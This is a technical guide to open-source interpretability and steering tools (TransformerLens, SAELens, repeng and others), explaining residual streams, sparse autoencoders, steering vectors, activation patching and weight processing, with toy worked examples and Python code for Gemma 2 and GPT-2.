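# Open-source tools for reading and steering the internals of neural networks

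## What the tools read and change

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Steering is a related practice that changes those numbers while the model runs, in order to change the text it produces. Both require software that can access a model mid-computation, and researchers mostly use a small set of free tools: TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia, NNsight with the remote service NDIF, and a few libraries that compute steering vectors. At the lowest level, these tools copy a list of numbers out of the model or replace it with a different list.

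### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download, is given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a list of 2,304 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Each of the model's 26 layers changes the stream only by adding to it.

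Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for the last token, "is", it computes a weight for every token up to that point and adds a weighted mix of what their streams contain. Information about "France" can reach the end of the prompt only by this route. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network) then works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two sums, which in simplified notation are:

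```
h_mid = h_in  + Attn(h_in, streams of earlier tokens)
h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)
```

The formulas leave out normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers to a standard size before each part uses them.

After the last layer, the residual stream of one token is the sum of 53 vectors: the embedding, 26 attention outputs and 26 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream is therefore a good place to intervene. After a middle layer, a researcher can read everything that the earlier layers have passed on for that token, and any change made there alters the input of every later layer.

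In the final step, the model predicts the next token from the stream. It multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score (a logit) for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total of the results. Only the last position matters for this prediction, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no other position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and it holds for every model of this type.

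A toy model with two numbers per token shows the whole process. Suppose the last token has the embedding (1, 0), attention adds (−2, 1) and the MLP adds (−2, 3). The stream ends at (−3, 4). Let the vocabulary have three tokens, "cake", "bride" and "court", with these columns in the unembedding matrix:

- cake: (1, 0)
- bride: (−0.6, 0.8)
- court: (−0.6, −0.8)

A token's score is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the stream. "Cake" gets −3, "bride" gets 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and "court" gets 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. After softmax, "bride" has a probability of 99.8%.

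### A hook in plain PyTorch

PyTorch, the library in which most open models run, lets a user attach a function, called a forward hook, to any building block of a network. PyTorch calls the hook each time the block finishes and passes it the block and the block's input and output. If the hook returns nothing, the run continues as before. If it returns a value, that value replaces the block's output, according to PyTorch's documentation. In the lines below, which extend an example from SAELens' *Usage Guide*, one hook reads the output of layer 12 and the other replaces it.

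```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "google/gemma-2-2b"
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
prompt = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)(
    "The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")
layer = model.model.layers[12]
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach().clone()

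def replace(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    new = torch.zeros_like(h)
    return (new, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else new

for hook in (read, replace):
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**prompt).logits
    handle.remove()
```

After the first run, `saved["h"]` holds one row of 2,304 numbers per token, and the model's prediction is unchanged. (Counting starts at zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.) The second run overwrites all those rows with zeros. Gemma 2's remaining layers contain no constant terms, so they also output zeros, and every token in the vocabulary gets the same score regardless of the prompt. The call to `handle.remove()` detaches the hook, which would otherwise keep changing every later run without any warning.

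These tools don't work through an ordinary chat service. The hook runs inside the model's computation, on the machine that holds the weights, and it needs the layer as an object in the user's program. A chat service sends back text, perhaps with the probabilities of a few tokens, and keeps the layers on its own servers. So the tools work on open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded. NDIF runs open-weight models on its own machines, so users don't need to own the hardware. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that some of the most ambitious earlier research used proprietary models, which made it harder for outsiders to build on.

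A saved activation is still 2,304 numbers without labels. The easiest way to read it is the logit lens, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes. The lens multiplies the stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there, and ranks the tokens by score. In the toy model, the stream after attention is (−1, 1), and "bride" already leads with a score of 1.4. The method needs no training, but it shows only the information that already points towards output tokens. On one test passage with the model GPT-Neo 2.7B, the rankings made no sense before layer 21.

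### Sparse autoencoders

Nothing in the residual stream encourages each number to stand for a single concept, such as France or cities. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. The neurons inside the MLP do have a special status, but they are still hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

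The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A network with two dimensions kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when the inputs were dense, but stored five features in a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours, when each feature was rare. Superposition would also help large models, because everything their neurons pass on has to fit through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a typical 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

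A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Lieberum and colleagues define it with two formulas:

```
f  = activation(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂  = W_dec f + b_dec
```

The first line is the encoder. It yields a long list f with one number per feature, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in f, plus a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make this loss small:

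```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)
```

The squared distance favors accuracy, the other term favors sparsity, and λ sets their relative weight. Bricken and colleagues used an older form of the penalty, which adds up the sizes of the active features instead of counting them.

The activation function also varies. The basic version is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A feature that matches an input only slightly should stay off. With ReLU, training can silence a weak match of 0.9 by lowering the feature's constant by 1, but this also reduces a strong match of 5 to 4. JumpReLU, which Lieberum and colleagues chose, sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged, so the 5 stays a 5. TopK keeps only the K largest entries.

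The smallest SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions, and the largest have about a million. If the model packs in more concepts than it has dimensions, as superposition proposes, 2,304 directions are too few to give each concept its own. But with more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum. The sparsity penalty selects among them by favouring sums with few terms. It is much less clear how large the set of directions should be, and Lieberum and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

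The toy model is small enough to do an SAE by hand. Give it three features in two dimensions, with the same three vectors as before for decoder directions:

- food: (1, 0)
- weddings: (−0.6, 0.8)
- law: (−0.6, −0.8)

In this example, both constants are zero, the nonlinearity is ReLU, and the encoder's rows equal the decoder's columns. (The Gemma Scope SAEs start training with this match, but the two diverge as training proceeds.) Encoding the activation (−3, 4) gives the products −3, 5 and −1.4, which ReLU turns into f = (0, 5, 0). Decoding gives 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), which recovers the activation exactly with one active feature. Three features fit into two dimensions here because each pair of directions is more than 90 degrees apart, so an activation along one feature's direction has negative products with the other two, and ReLU sets those to zero.

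The trick fails when two features are on together. Food at 5 and weddings at 5 add up to the activation (2, 4). The encoder's products are 2, 2 and −4.4, so f = (2, 2, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.8, 1.6). The SAE identifies the right two features but gives each a value of 2 instead of 5. The error term is (1.2, 2.4), which adds 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2 to the loss. Setting f = (5, 5, 0) would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but this encoder cannot compute those values in one multiplication. Bricken and colleagues note that recovering the ideal sparse sum is a very hard computational problem in general, and they accepted an approximate method partly because the language model has no way to solve that problem either.

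Training does not label directions with words such as "food" or "weddings", so someone has to add the labels afterwards. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the texts on which a feature is active and ask a language model what they have in common. The resulting label is a guess from examples and can be wrong.

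Most people download SAEs because training them at this scale takes so much computing power. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400, with over 30 million features in total, using more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

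### Steering

Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs:

```
h' = h + αv
```

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Steering changes one line of the code above, which becomes `new = h + alpha * v` in place of the zeros. The vector can be the decoder direction of an SAE feature, or a researcher can compute it from prompts that differ in the trait of interest. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the activations for another prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In a larger test with GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings produced wedding-related text in over 90% of completions at the best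 layer, compared with about 2% without it.

In the toy model, start again from h = (−3, 4), where "bride" has 99.8%, and steer towards food with v = (1, 0).

| α | h' | food | weddings | law | most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 | bride, 99.8% |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | bride, 83% |
| 10 | (7, 4) | 7 | 0 | 0 | cake, over 99.9% |
| −4 | (−7, 4) | 0 | 7.4 | 1 | bride, 99.8% |

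At α = 4 the food feature turns on, and weddings drops by almost half although it was not changed directly. At α = 10 the original content is gone. With a negative α, subtracting food had nothing to suppress, because food was already at zero. Instead, it strengthened weddings and switched on a little law. This differs from the usual reading of the sign, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as positive strengths amplifying a trait and negative ones suppressing it. Using only two dimensions exaggerates these side effects, since 2,304 dimensions leave room for many directions that barely overlap. Some side effects remain even then, because 16,384 directions cannot all be at right angles in 2,304 dimensions.

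Real models are also sensitive to steering strength. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, the programmer vgel subtracted an honesty vector from a model and asked it for an excuse to give a boss after a late night. At a strength of −2, the model claimed that the sky was green, while at −1.5 it told a believable lie about a work event. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also reports that large coefficients quickly make the text incoherent.

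Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of v. Turner and colleagues describe values below 15 as typical, while *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tries values from 0 to 2.5, and a user can't rely on either range to choose a strength for a new vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) addresses this by multiplying the vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so that the coefficient can be read as a fraction of that length. In the toy example, the stream (−3, 4) has length 5 and v has length 1. A strength of 4 therefore adds a vector 0.8 times as long as the stream, and a strength of 10 adds one twice as long, which helps explain why the original content is lost.

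Hussein and colleagues steer with an SAE by raising one entry of f, decoding, and replacing the activation with the reconstruction. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, raising an entry by α adds α times that feature's direction, just as the steering formula does. But replacing the activation also drops the error term. In the toy case of (2, 4), the swap moves the stream to (0.8, 1.6) even if no entry is raised. Adding αv to the original activation avoids that.

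Steering is appealing partly because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little overhead at run time (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). A single experiment needs only the plain hook above. The specialised tools save users from having to find the right layer in each new model, train SAEs or rent a cluster. For steering vectors, vgel wrote the library repeng, and Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a steering framework based on the fast inference engine vLLM.

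| Task | Tool | What it adds to a plain hook |
|---|---|---|
| Hook activations | TransformerLens | Named hook points inside the model |
| Load an SAE | SAELens | Published SAEs, ready to run on activations from any of these libraries |
| Browse features | Neuronpedia | Dashboards and steering in a web browser |
| Inspect a very large model | NNsight with NDIF | Access to a model on remote hardware |
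| Compute a steering vector | repeng, or EasySteer for vLLM | A vector from contrastive pairs, in about a minute for a 7-billion-parameter model with repeng |

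## TransformerLens for hooking activations on your own machine

TransformerLens is a Python library that loads an open-weight model and names the places inside it where a user can attach a hook. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, originally as EasyTransformer, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In the README, he recalls that there was good free software for using and training models, but very little for studying their internals. He took much of the interface from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built inside Anthropic.

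Two software engineers have run the project since then, Bryce Meyer from April 2024 and Jonah Larson from February 2026. Both had users who wanted to study models the library couldn't load. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer called this one of the most common complaints he heard from users. He later raised money for a fix on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. One supporter there counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the package. Nanda paid for the first two months of work, and the fix became the main change in version 3.0, which Larson released on 17 April 2026.

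### The old loader and the new one

A plain PyTorch hook captures only what enters or leaves a module, one of the network's building blocks. Many useful numbers stay inside a module. For example, the attention weights, which set how much the last token takes from "France", exist only between two lines of code inside the attention module. Nanda got around this by writing his own transformer and inserting a small module called a `HookPoint` at each such place. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a `HookPoint` passes its input through unchanged and gives PyTorch's ordinary hooks a named place to attach.

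TransformerLens's HookedTransformer class loads models such as GPT-2 and Llama by copying their published weights into the library's own code, rearranged to fit. Every model then has the same hook points with the same shapes, so an analysis written for one runs on the others. But someone has to reimplement each new architecture by hand, and a small mistake produces a model that runs normally but computes something slightly different from the original. Meyer wrote on Manifund that version 2 supported about 200 models.

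The new class, TransformerBridge, like NNsight, keeps the original model from Hugging Face, the site and software library through which most open models are shared. For each architecture, a developer writes an adapter, a file that records which part of the Hugging Face model performs which function. For example, GPT-2 computes the three inputs to attention (queries, keys and values) in one multiplication, while Llama uses three. The GPT-2 adapter splits the combined result, so both models have a hook point for the queries.

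For many architectures, the bridge recomputes part of attention itself instead of running the original code, because Hugging Face's attention code has no building block at the attention weights either. This brings back some of the old risk, as the commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* shows. When the developers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the recomputation assumed Llama's way of encoding token positions, and some scores were off by up to 13.6, enough to multiply a token's odds by about 800,000. Another bug left the bridge's wrappers permanently in training mode, so models whose settings include dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, could give different outputs for the same prompt. The developers fixed both bugs over the summer of 2026. Anyone on an earlier 3.x version can check for the dropout bug by running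 a prompt twice, and for most other bugs by comparing the scores with those of the plain Hugging Face model.

### What "supported" and "verified" mean

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, including fine-tuned copies that people upload. A model counts as supported if an adapter exists for its architecture, even if no one has tried it.

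"Verified" is a stronger claim. The test program, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* documents, has four phases:

1. Compare the bridge's results with the original Hugging Face model.
2. Compare them with the HookedTransformer version.
3. Repeat that comparison after weight processing, a rewriting of the weights that changes some activations.
4. Let the bridge write some text, and have GPT-2 score its quality.

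By default, the program takes the ten most downloaded untested models of each architecture, so one pass over 48 architectures covers at most 480 of the 9,000. Large models are the most likely to be left out, because the first phase holds two copies in memory. A model with 35 billion parameters at four bytes each needs 140 GB per copy, or 280 GB in total. The commit log lists the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and several MiniMax models of over 100 billion parameters as still to be tested on large enough hardware. The developers had tested the adapter only on tiny versions of these models with random weights. Such a test can catch a wrong connection or a missing normalisation step, but it can't show how rounding errors build up over the layers of the full model.

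TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* warns that the text score applies only to English. Meta's translation model M2M100 scored 38.6 out of 100, although its output matched the original token for token, because the test didn't specify a target language. The first phase matters most for reading activations. The function `check_model_support` takes a model's name and returns separate entries for whether the library supports the model and whether anyone has verified it.

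### Reading and changing activations

The first step is to load the model. These lines load Gemma 2 2B and read the residual stream after each of its 26 layers:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-2-2b")
names = [f"blocks.{i}.hook_out" for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers)]

with torch.no_grad():
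    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
        "The capital of France is", names_filter=names)

print(cache["blocks.12.hook_out"].shape)   # torch.Size([1, 6, 2304])
```

`boot_transformers` downloads the model, picks the adapter and registers the hook points. Google asks users to accept a licence for Gemma, so the download needs a Hugging Face access token in the `HF_TOKEN` environment variable. The weights load at four bytes per parameter, about 10.5 GB here. Setting `dtype=torch.bfloat16` halves that.

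`run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the scores and a dictionary of activations. Without `names_filter`, it saves the activations at every hook point in the model. The shape in the last line means one prompt, six positions and 2,304 numbers per position. The sentence has five tokens, but the library adds a start-of-text marker before them. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference page for the class, this marker causes most off-by-one errors in positions. The library adds it by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when they are otherwise inactive. Qwen's models have no such marker, and for one of them the library used the token that ends a chat turn instead. The model then generated no text until the developers turned the marker off.

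The third call, `run_with_hooks`, changes activations during a run. The next example removes one attention head. (Each layer's attention part consists of several heads, which compute their own weights and work side by side.)

```python
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)

def remove_head_3(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of France is",
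    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head_3)])
```

A hook function receives the activation and the hook point, and its return value works as in plain PyTorch. `run_with_hooks` detaches its hooks when the run ends, but hooks attached with `add_hook` stay on for later runs until `reset_hooks()` removes them.

The first line of the example is there because `hook_z` is a name from HookedTransformer. The bridge has its own names, which mostly end in `hook_in` or `hook_out`:

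| Activation in layer 5 | HookedTransformer name | TransformerBridge name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Queries | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Attention weights | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` |
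| MLP output | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |

The project's documents differ on when the old names work. Larson and the TransformerLens migration guide describe them as available on any bridge, but according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they register only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode`. Making the call is the safe choice because it also reshapes some activations to match the old layout. Without this reshaping, `hook_z` would have no separate axis for heads, and the example would stop with an indexing error. The option `no_processing=True` leaves the weights unchanged.

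The list of names in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* is also confusing because it gives `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` two meanings, the output of attention and the residual stream after attention. In most architectures, attention returns only what it adds to the stream, so the first meaning should be correct. The stream after attention is then the sum of `blocks.5.hook_in` and `blocks.5.attn.hook_out`.

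### Activation patching

Reading an activation shows what information it contains, but not whether the model uses that information. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the second run's answer changes.

In the two-number toy model, attention added (−2, 1) and the MLP added (−2, 3) on the wedding prompt. This took the stream from (1, 0) to (−3, 4) and gave scores of 5 for "bride" and −1.4 for "court". A second prompt, about a trial, ends in the same token, so the stream again starts at (1, 0). If attention adds (−2, −1) and the MLP adds (−2, −3), the stream ends at (−3, −4) and the two scores swap. The measure is the score of "bride" minus the score of "court".

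| Run | Final stream | "bride" minus "court" | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding prompt | (−3, 4) | 6.4 | 100% |
| Trial prompt | (−3, −4) | −6.4 | 0% |
| Trial prompt with the wedding run's MLP output | (−3, 2) | 3.2 | 75% |
| Trial prompt with the wedding run's attention output | (−3, 4) | 6.4 | 100% |

The shares add up to 175% because the MLP works on what attention has added, so they can't be read as each part's contribution to the answer. Patching attention gives the MLP the wedding run's input, and the MLP then produces the wedding run's output, so its 75% is also counted in attention's share. Patching attention while holding the MLP at its trial output would give (−3, −2) and close only 25% of the gap, which is attention's direct effect on the scores.

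On Gemma, the same experiment can show where the model keeps the country in "The capital of France is" and at which layer the information moves. The code continues from the first example:

```python
clean = bridge.to_tokens("The capital of France is")
other = bridge.to_tokens("The capital of Italy is")
assert clean.shape == other.shape

paris = bridge.to_single_token(" Paris")
rome = bridge.to_single_token(" Rome")

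def lead(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, paris] - logits[0, -1, rome]).item()

with torch.no_grad():
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(clean, names_filter=names)
    high, low = lead(logits), lead(bridge(other))

    for name in names:
        for pos in (4, 5):            # the country, then "is"
            def patch(h, hook):
                h = h.clone()
                h[:, pos] = cache[name][:, pos]
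                return h
            score = lead(bridge.run_with_hooks(
                other, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)]))
            print(name, pos, round((score - low) / (high - low), 2))
```

Each printed number is the share of the gap that one patch closes. The two results for the last layer are known in advance, so they are a good check on the code. After layer 25 no attention is left to move information between positions, so patching the country must give 0 and patching "is" must give 1. The early layers will probably show the opposite, because the activation at "is" does not yet contain much information about France. In the layers in between, where the effect moves from the country to "is", attention copies over the information that decides the answer.

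The patch needs `pos` because without it, as in the short example in *The Hook System*, it would replace the stream at every position. All later layers would then receive exactly what they received in the first run, so the result would be 1 at every layer whatever the model does. The prompts also need the same number of tokens, or position 4 would hold different words in the two runs.

HookedTransformer could save time on such a sweep by starting from the stream at a middle layer. The bridge cannot do this because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers. Its `start_at_layer` option raises an error, so each of the 52 patched runs starts from the first layer. The bridge can stop early with `stop_at_layer`, which is useful when you only need activations from the lower half of the model.

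### Weight processing

HookedTransformer also rewrote a model's weights when loading it. This preserves the model's predictions but changes some of the activations a hook reads, so the same hook point can give different numbers in an old notebook and a new one.

The most important step concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2 and many other models. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift s. A weight matrix W with a constant c always follows. If x̂ is the vector after the division, the result is:

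```
y = W (g ⊙ x̂ + s) + c
  = (W diag(g)) x̂ + (W s + c)
```

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second line applies a new matrix to x̂ and adds a new constant. Both depend only on the weights, so the library can compute them once and drop g and s, a step called folding.

For example, a residual stream of (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to x̂ = (−1, 1). With scale g = (3, 0.5) and shift s = (1, 0), LayerNorm outputs (−2, 0.5). If the next layer has the single weight row W = (2, 4) and bias c = 0, then y = −4 + 2 = −2. After folding, the row is (6, 2) and the constant is 2, so y = −6 + 2 + 2 = −2 again. But a hook placed after the normalisation now reads (−1, 1) instead of (−2, 0.5).

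Folding helps when a researcher wants to divide a score among the parts of the model that wrote into the stream, a method known as direct logit attribution. Suppose attention wrote (1, 0) of this stream and the MLP wrote (0, 3). Subtracting their means gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Multiplying these by the folded row gives +2 for attention and −6 for the MLP, and adding the constant 2 gives the correct total of −2. The raw row (2, 4) gives −1 and +3, and both signs are wrong because it leaves out the scale that the model applies first. The logit lens has the same problem if a user multiplies the stream by the raw unembedding matrix and forgets the final normalisation's scale.

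The library's other default steps rely on similar identities:

- **Centring what each layer writes.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so the library can remove it earlier, from the weights that write into the stream. This does change the residual stream itself: (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1).
- **Centring the unembedding matrix.** Softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The toy model's scores of −3, 5 and −1.4 become −3.2, 4.8 and −1.6, and the probabilities stay the same.
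- **Folding value biases.** The attention weights for a token sum to one. A constant added to every value vector therefore comes out of the weighted mix unchanged, and the library can add it once at the end.

The first of these works only for normalisation that subtracts a mean. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides by the typical size of the entries without subtracting a mean, so (1, 3) and (−1, 1) give different results. Some models also normalise the output of attention before adding it to the stream, which rules out centring the weights that produce it. According to the commit log, the adapter skips the steps that don't apply to EXAONE 4.0 and BitNet.

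Processing the weights by default made sense for HookedTransformer, because attribution was a large part of the research the library was written for and HookedTransformer copied the weights into its own code anyway. The bridge, however, is meant to match the Hugging Face model, and centring the unembedding matrix is enough to shift every score. Rewritten weights also round differently. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, because a tiny rounding difference can change which MLPs are used when the choice is close. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends skipping the processing for these models.

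Since version 3.0 the processing happens only on request:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The call overwrites the weights, so undoing it means reloading the model, and the developers warn against making the call twice. A user who ports old code and leaves the call out will get different numbers but no error message. Anything fitted to activations has to be used with the same setting it was trained with. For example, an SAE trained on GPT-2's centred stream is fitted to inputs like (−1, 1) and will encode (1, 3) incorrectly.

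### What a full cache costs in memory

The size of a cache follows from the shapes of the activations. Gemma 2 2B has eight attention heads per layer, an MLP with 9,216 inner neurons and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens at four bytes per number, the main items are:

| Activation | Numbers | One layer | All 26 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream leaving the layer | 1,000 × 2,304 | 9.2 MB | 240 MB |
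| MLP neurons | 1,000 × 9,216 | 37 MB | 958 MB |
| Attention scores before softmax | 8 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 32 MB | 832 MB |
| Attention weights after softmax | 8 × 1,000 × 1,000 | 32 MB | 832 MB |
| Final scores | 1,000 × 256,000 | | 1,024 MB, once |

These come to about 3.9 GB. The full cache is larger, because it also holds the inputs and outputs of every smaller component. With longer prompts, the attention rows take up the most memory, since they grow with the square of the prompt length. At 8,000 tokens, the residual stream takes 1.9 GB across all layers, while the attention weights and the scores before softmax take 53 GB each.

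Using a filter to save only selected activations avoids most of this memory use. The residual stream at a single layer takes only 9.2 MB for the 1,000-token prompt. `run_with_cache` also accepts `device="cpu"`, which moves the saved activations from the graphics card to ordinary memory. If only the last token matters, a hook that saves just that token's row at each layer needs 240 kB for the whole model.

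### Limits at release and since

Version 3.0 came out without tested support for splitting a model across several graphics cards or for quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. HookedTransformer had supported both, and Larson planned to restore them within about three months. By June 2026, `boot_transformers` accepted `device_map` and `n_devices` for using several cards, and `n_ctx` for changing the maximum prompt length. It also accepted a model the user had already loaded through Hugging Face, including a quantized one. The migration guide still listed `n_devices` and `n_ctx` as removed, so the reference page is the better source for these options. The commit log shows a set of multi-card tests and several bug fixes from around early August, which is a reason to use a recent version for multi-card work.

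The *transformer-lens* entry on depscope, a third-party package index, listed version 3.1.0 by early May. By early September the developers had merged a batch of more than thirty further adapters, including ones for Llama 4, Gemma 4 and several models that take images or sound. They had also added JacobianLens, a relative of the logit lens. It uses a fitted matrix to map the residual stream from a middle layer to the final layer, then reads the result. The log lists Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author of those adapters, in line with Larson's plan at release to have Claude write the first draft of each. The verification scores matter more when Claude writes the draft, because a contributor may not know the architecture well enough to spot a mistake by eye.

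TransformerLens has less support for models that aren't standard transformers. Larson described the support for Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running state, as a rough proof of concept. In June the four-phase test did not cover Mamba. The later log includes scores for Falcon Mamba, so the test now seems to cover Mamba at least partly, although the developers ran it on a tiny version and left the 7-billion-parameter model for later.

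HookedTransformer works throughout the 3.x versions, but the next major version will remove it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. That version will also remove the short model names, such as "gpt2" for "openai-community/gpt2", and Larson lists the old hook names as candidates for removal. Migrating a notebook that uses only the calls shown above requires a new import, a new loading line and, if the notebook relied on processed weights, one call to `enable_compatibility_mode`.

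## SAELens for loading sparse autoencoders

SAELens is a Python library that loads a published sparse autoencoder and uses it to split a saved activation into features. Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin wrote it, and Chanin now leads its development. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), the library belongs to Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

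The first version of SAELens came out on 6 April 2024 and version 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025, according to the *sae-lens* entry in piwheels, a Python package index. Version 6 was a rewrite that broke existing code. It gave each SAE architecture its own class, changed how SAEs load, and separated SAE training from the code for language models, so that users could also train SAEs on vision models. By 1 May 2026 the library had reached 6.43.0, its 239th version, according to DepScope's *sae-lens* entry. That is about one release every three days, so there are almost certainly later versions by now. Because the library changes so often, it helps to record the version number next to any result.

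### The loading call

One call downloads an SAE and returns it ready to use:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae_id = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
release = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)
```

`release` is the name of a collection of SAEs, and `sae_id` picks one of them. A registry file in the SAELens source code maps these names to files on Hugging Face. SAEs trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face don't need a registry entry. For those, `release` is the name of the Hugging Face repository and `sae_id` is the path inside it. SAEs in another library's file format need a custom loader, which the user has to write if nobody has contributed one.

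Google trained several SAEs for the same layer and width, which differ in how many features they activate. According to Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the one labeled "canonical" has an average number of active features per token closest to 100.

Loading code copied from older pages often fails. Before version 6, `SAE.from_pretrained` returned three values (the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each feature fires), and many examples still unpack three. It now returns only the SAE, and `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity` returns all three. The example in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the model card for a newer collection, has this problem and two more. It uses the release name `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, but the SAELens guide lists `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. It also tries to load an SAE for layer 12 of 34, but according to the card, the SAEs in that folder are only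 at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. That line is probably left over from another model's card.

### Which SAEs are available

The two largest families come from Google DeepMind. The sizes for the first are those that Lieberum and colleagues list.

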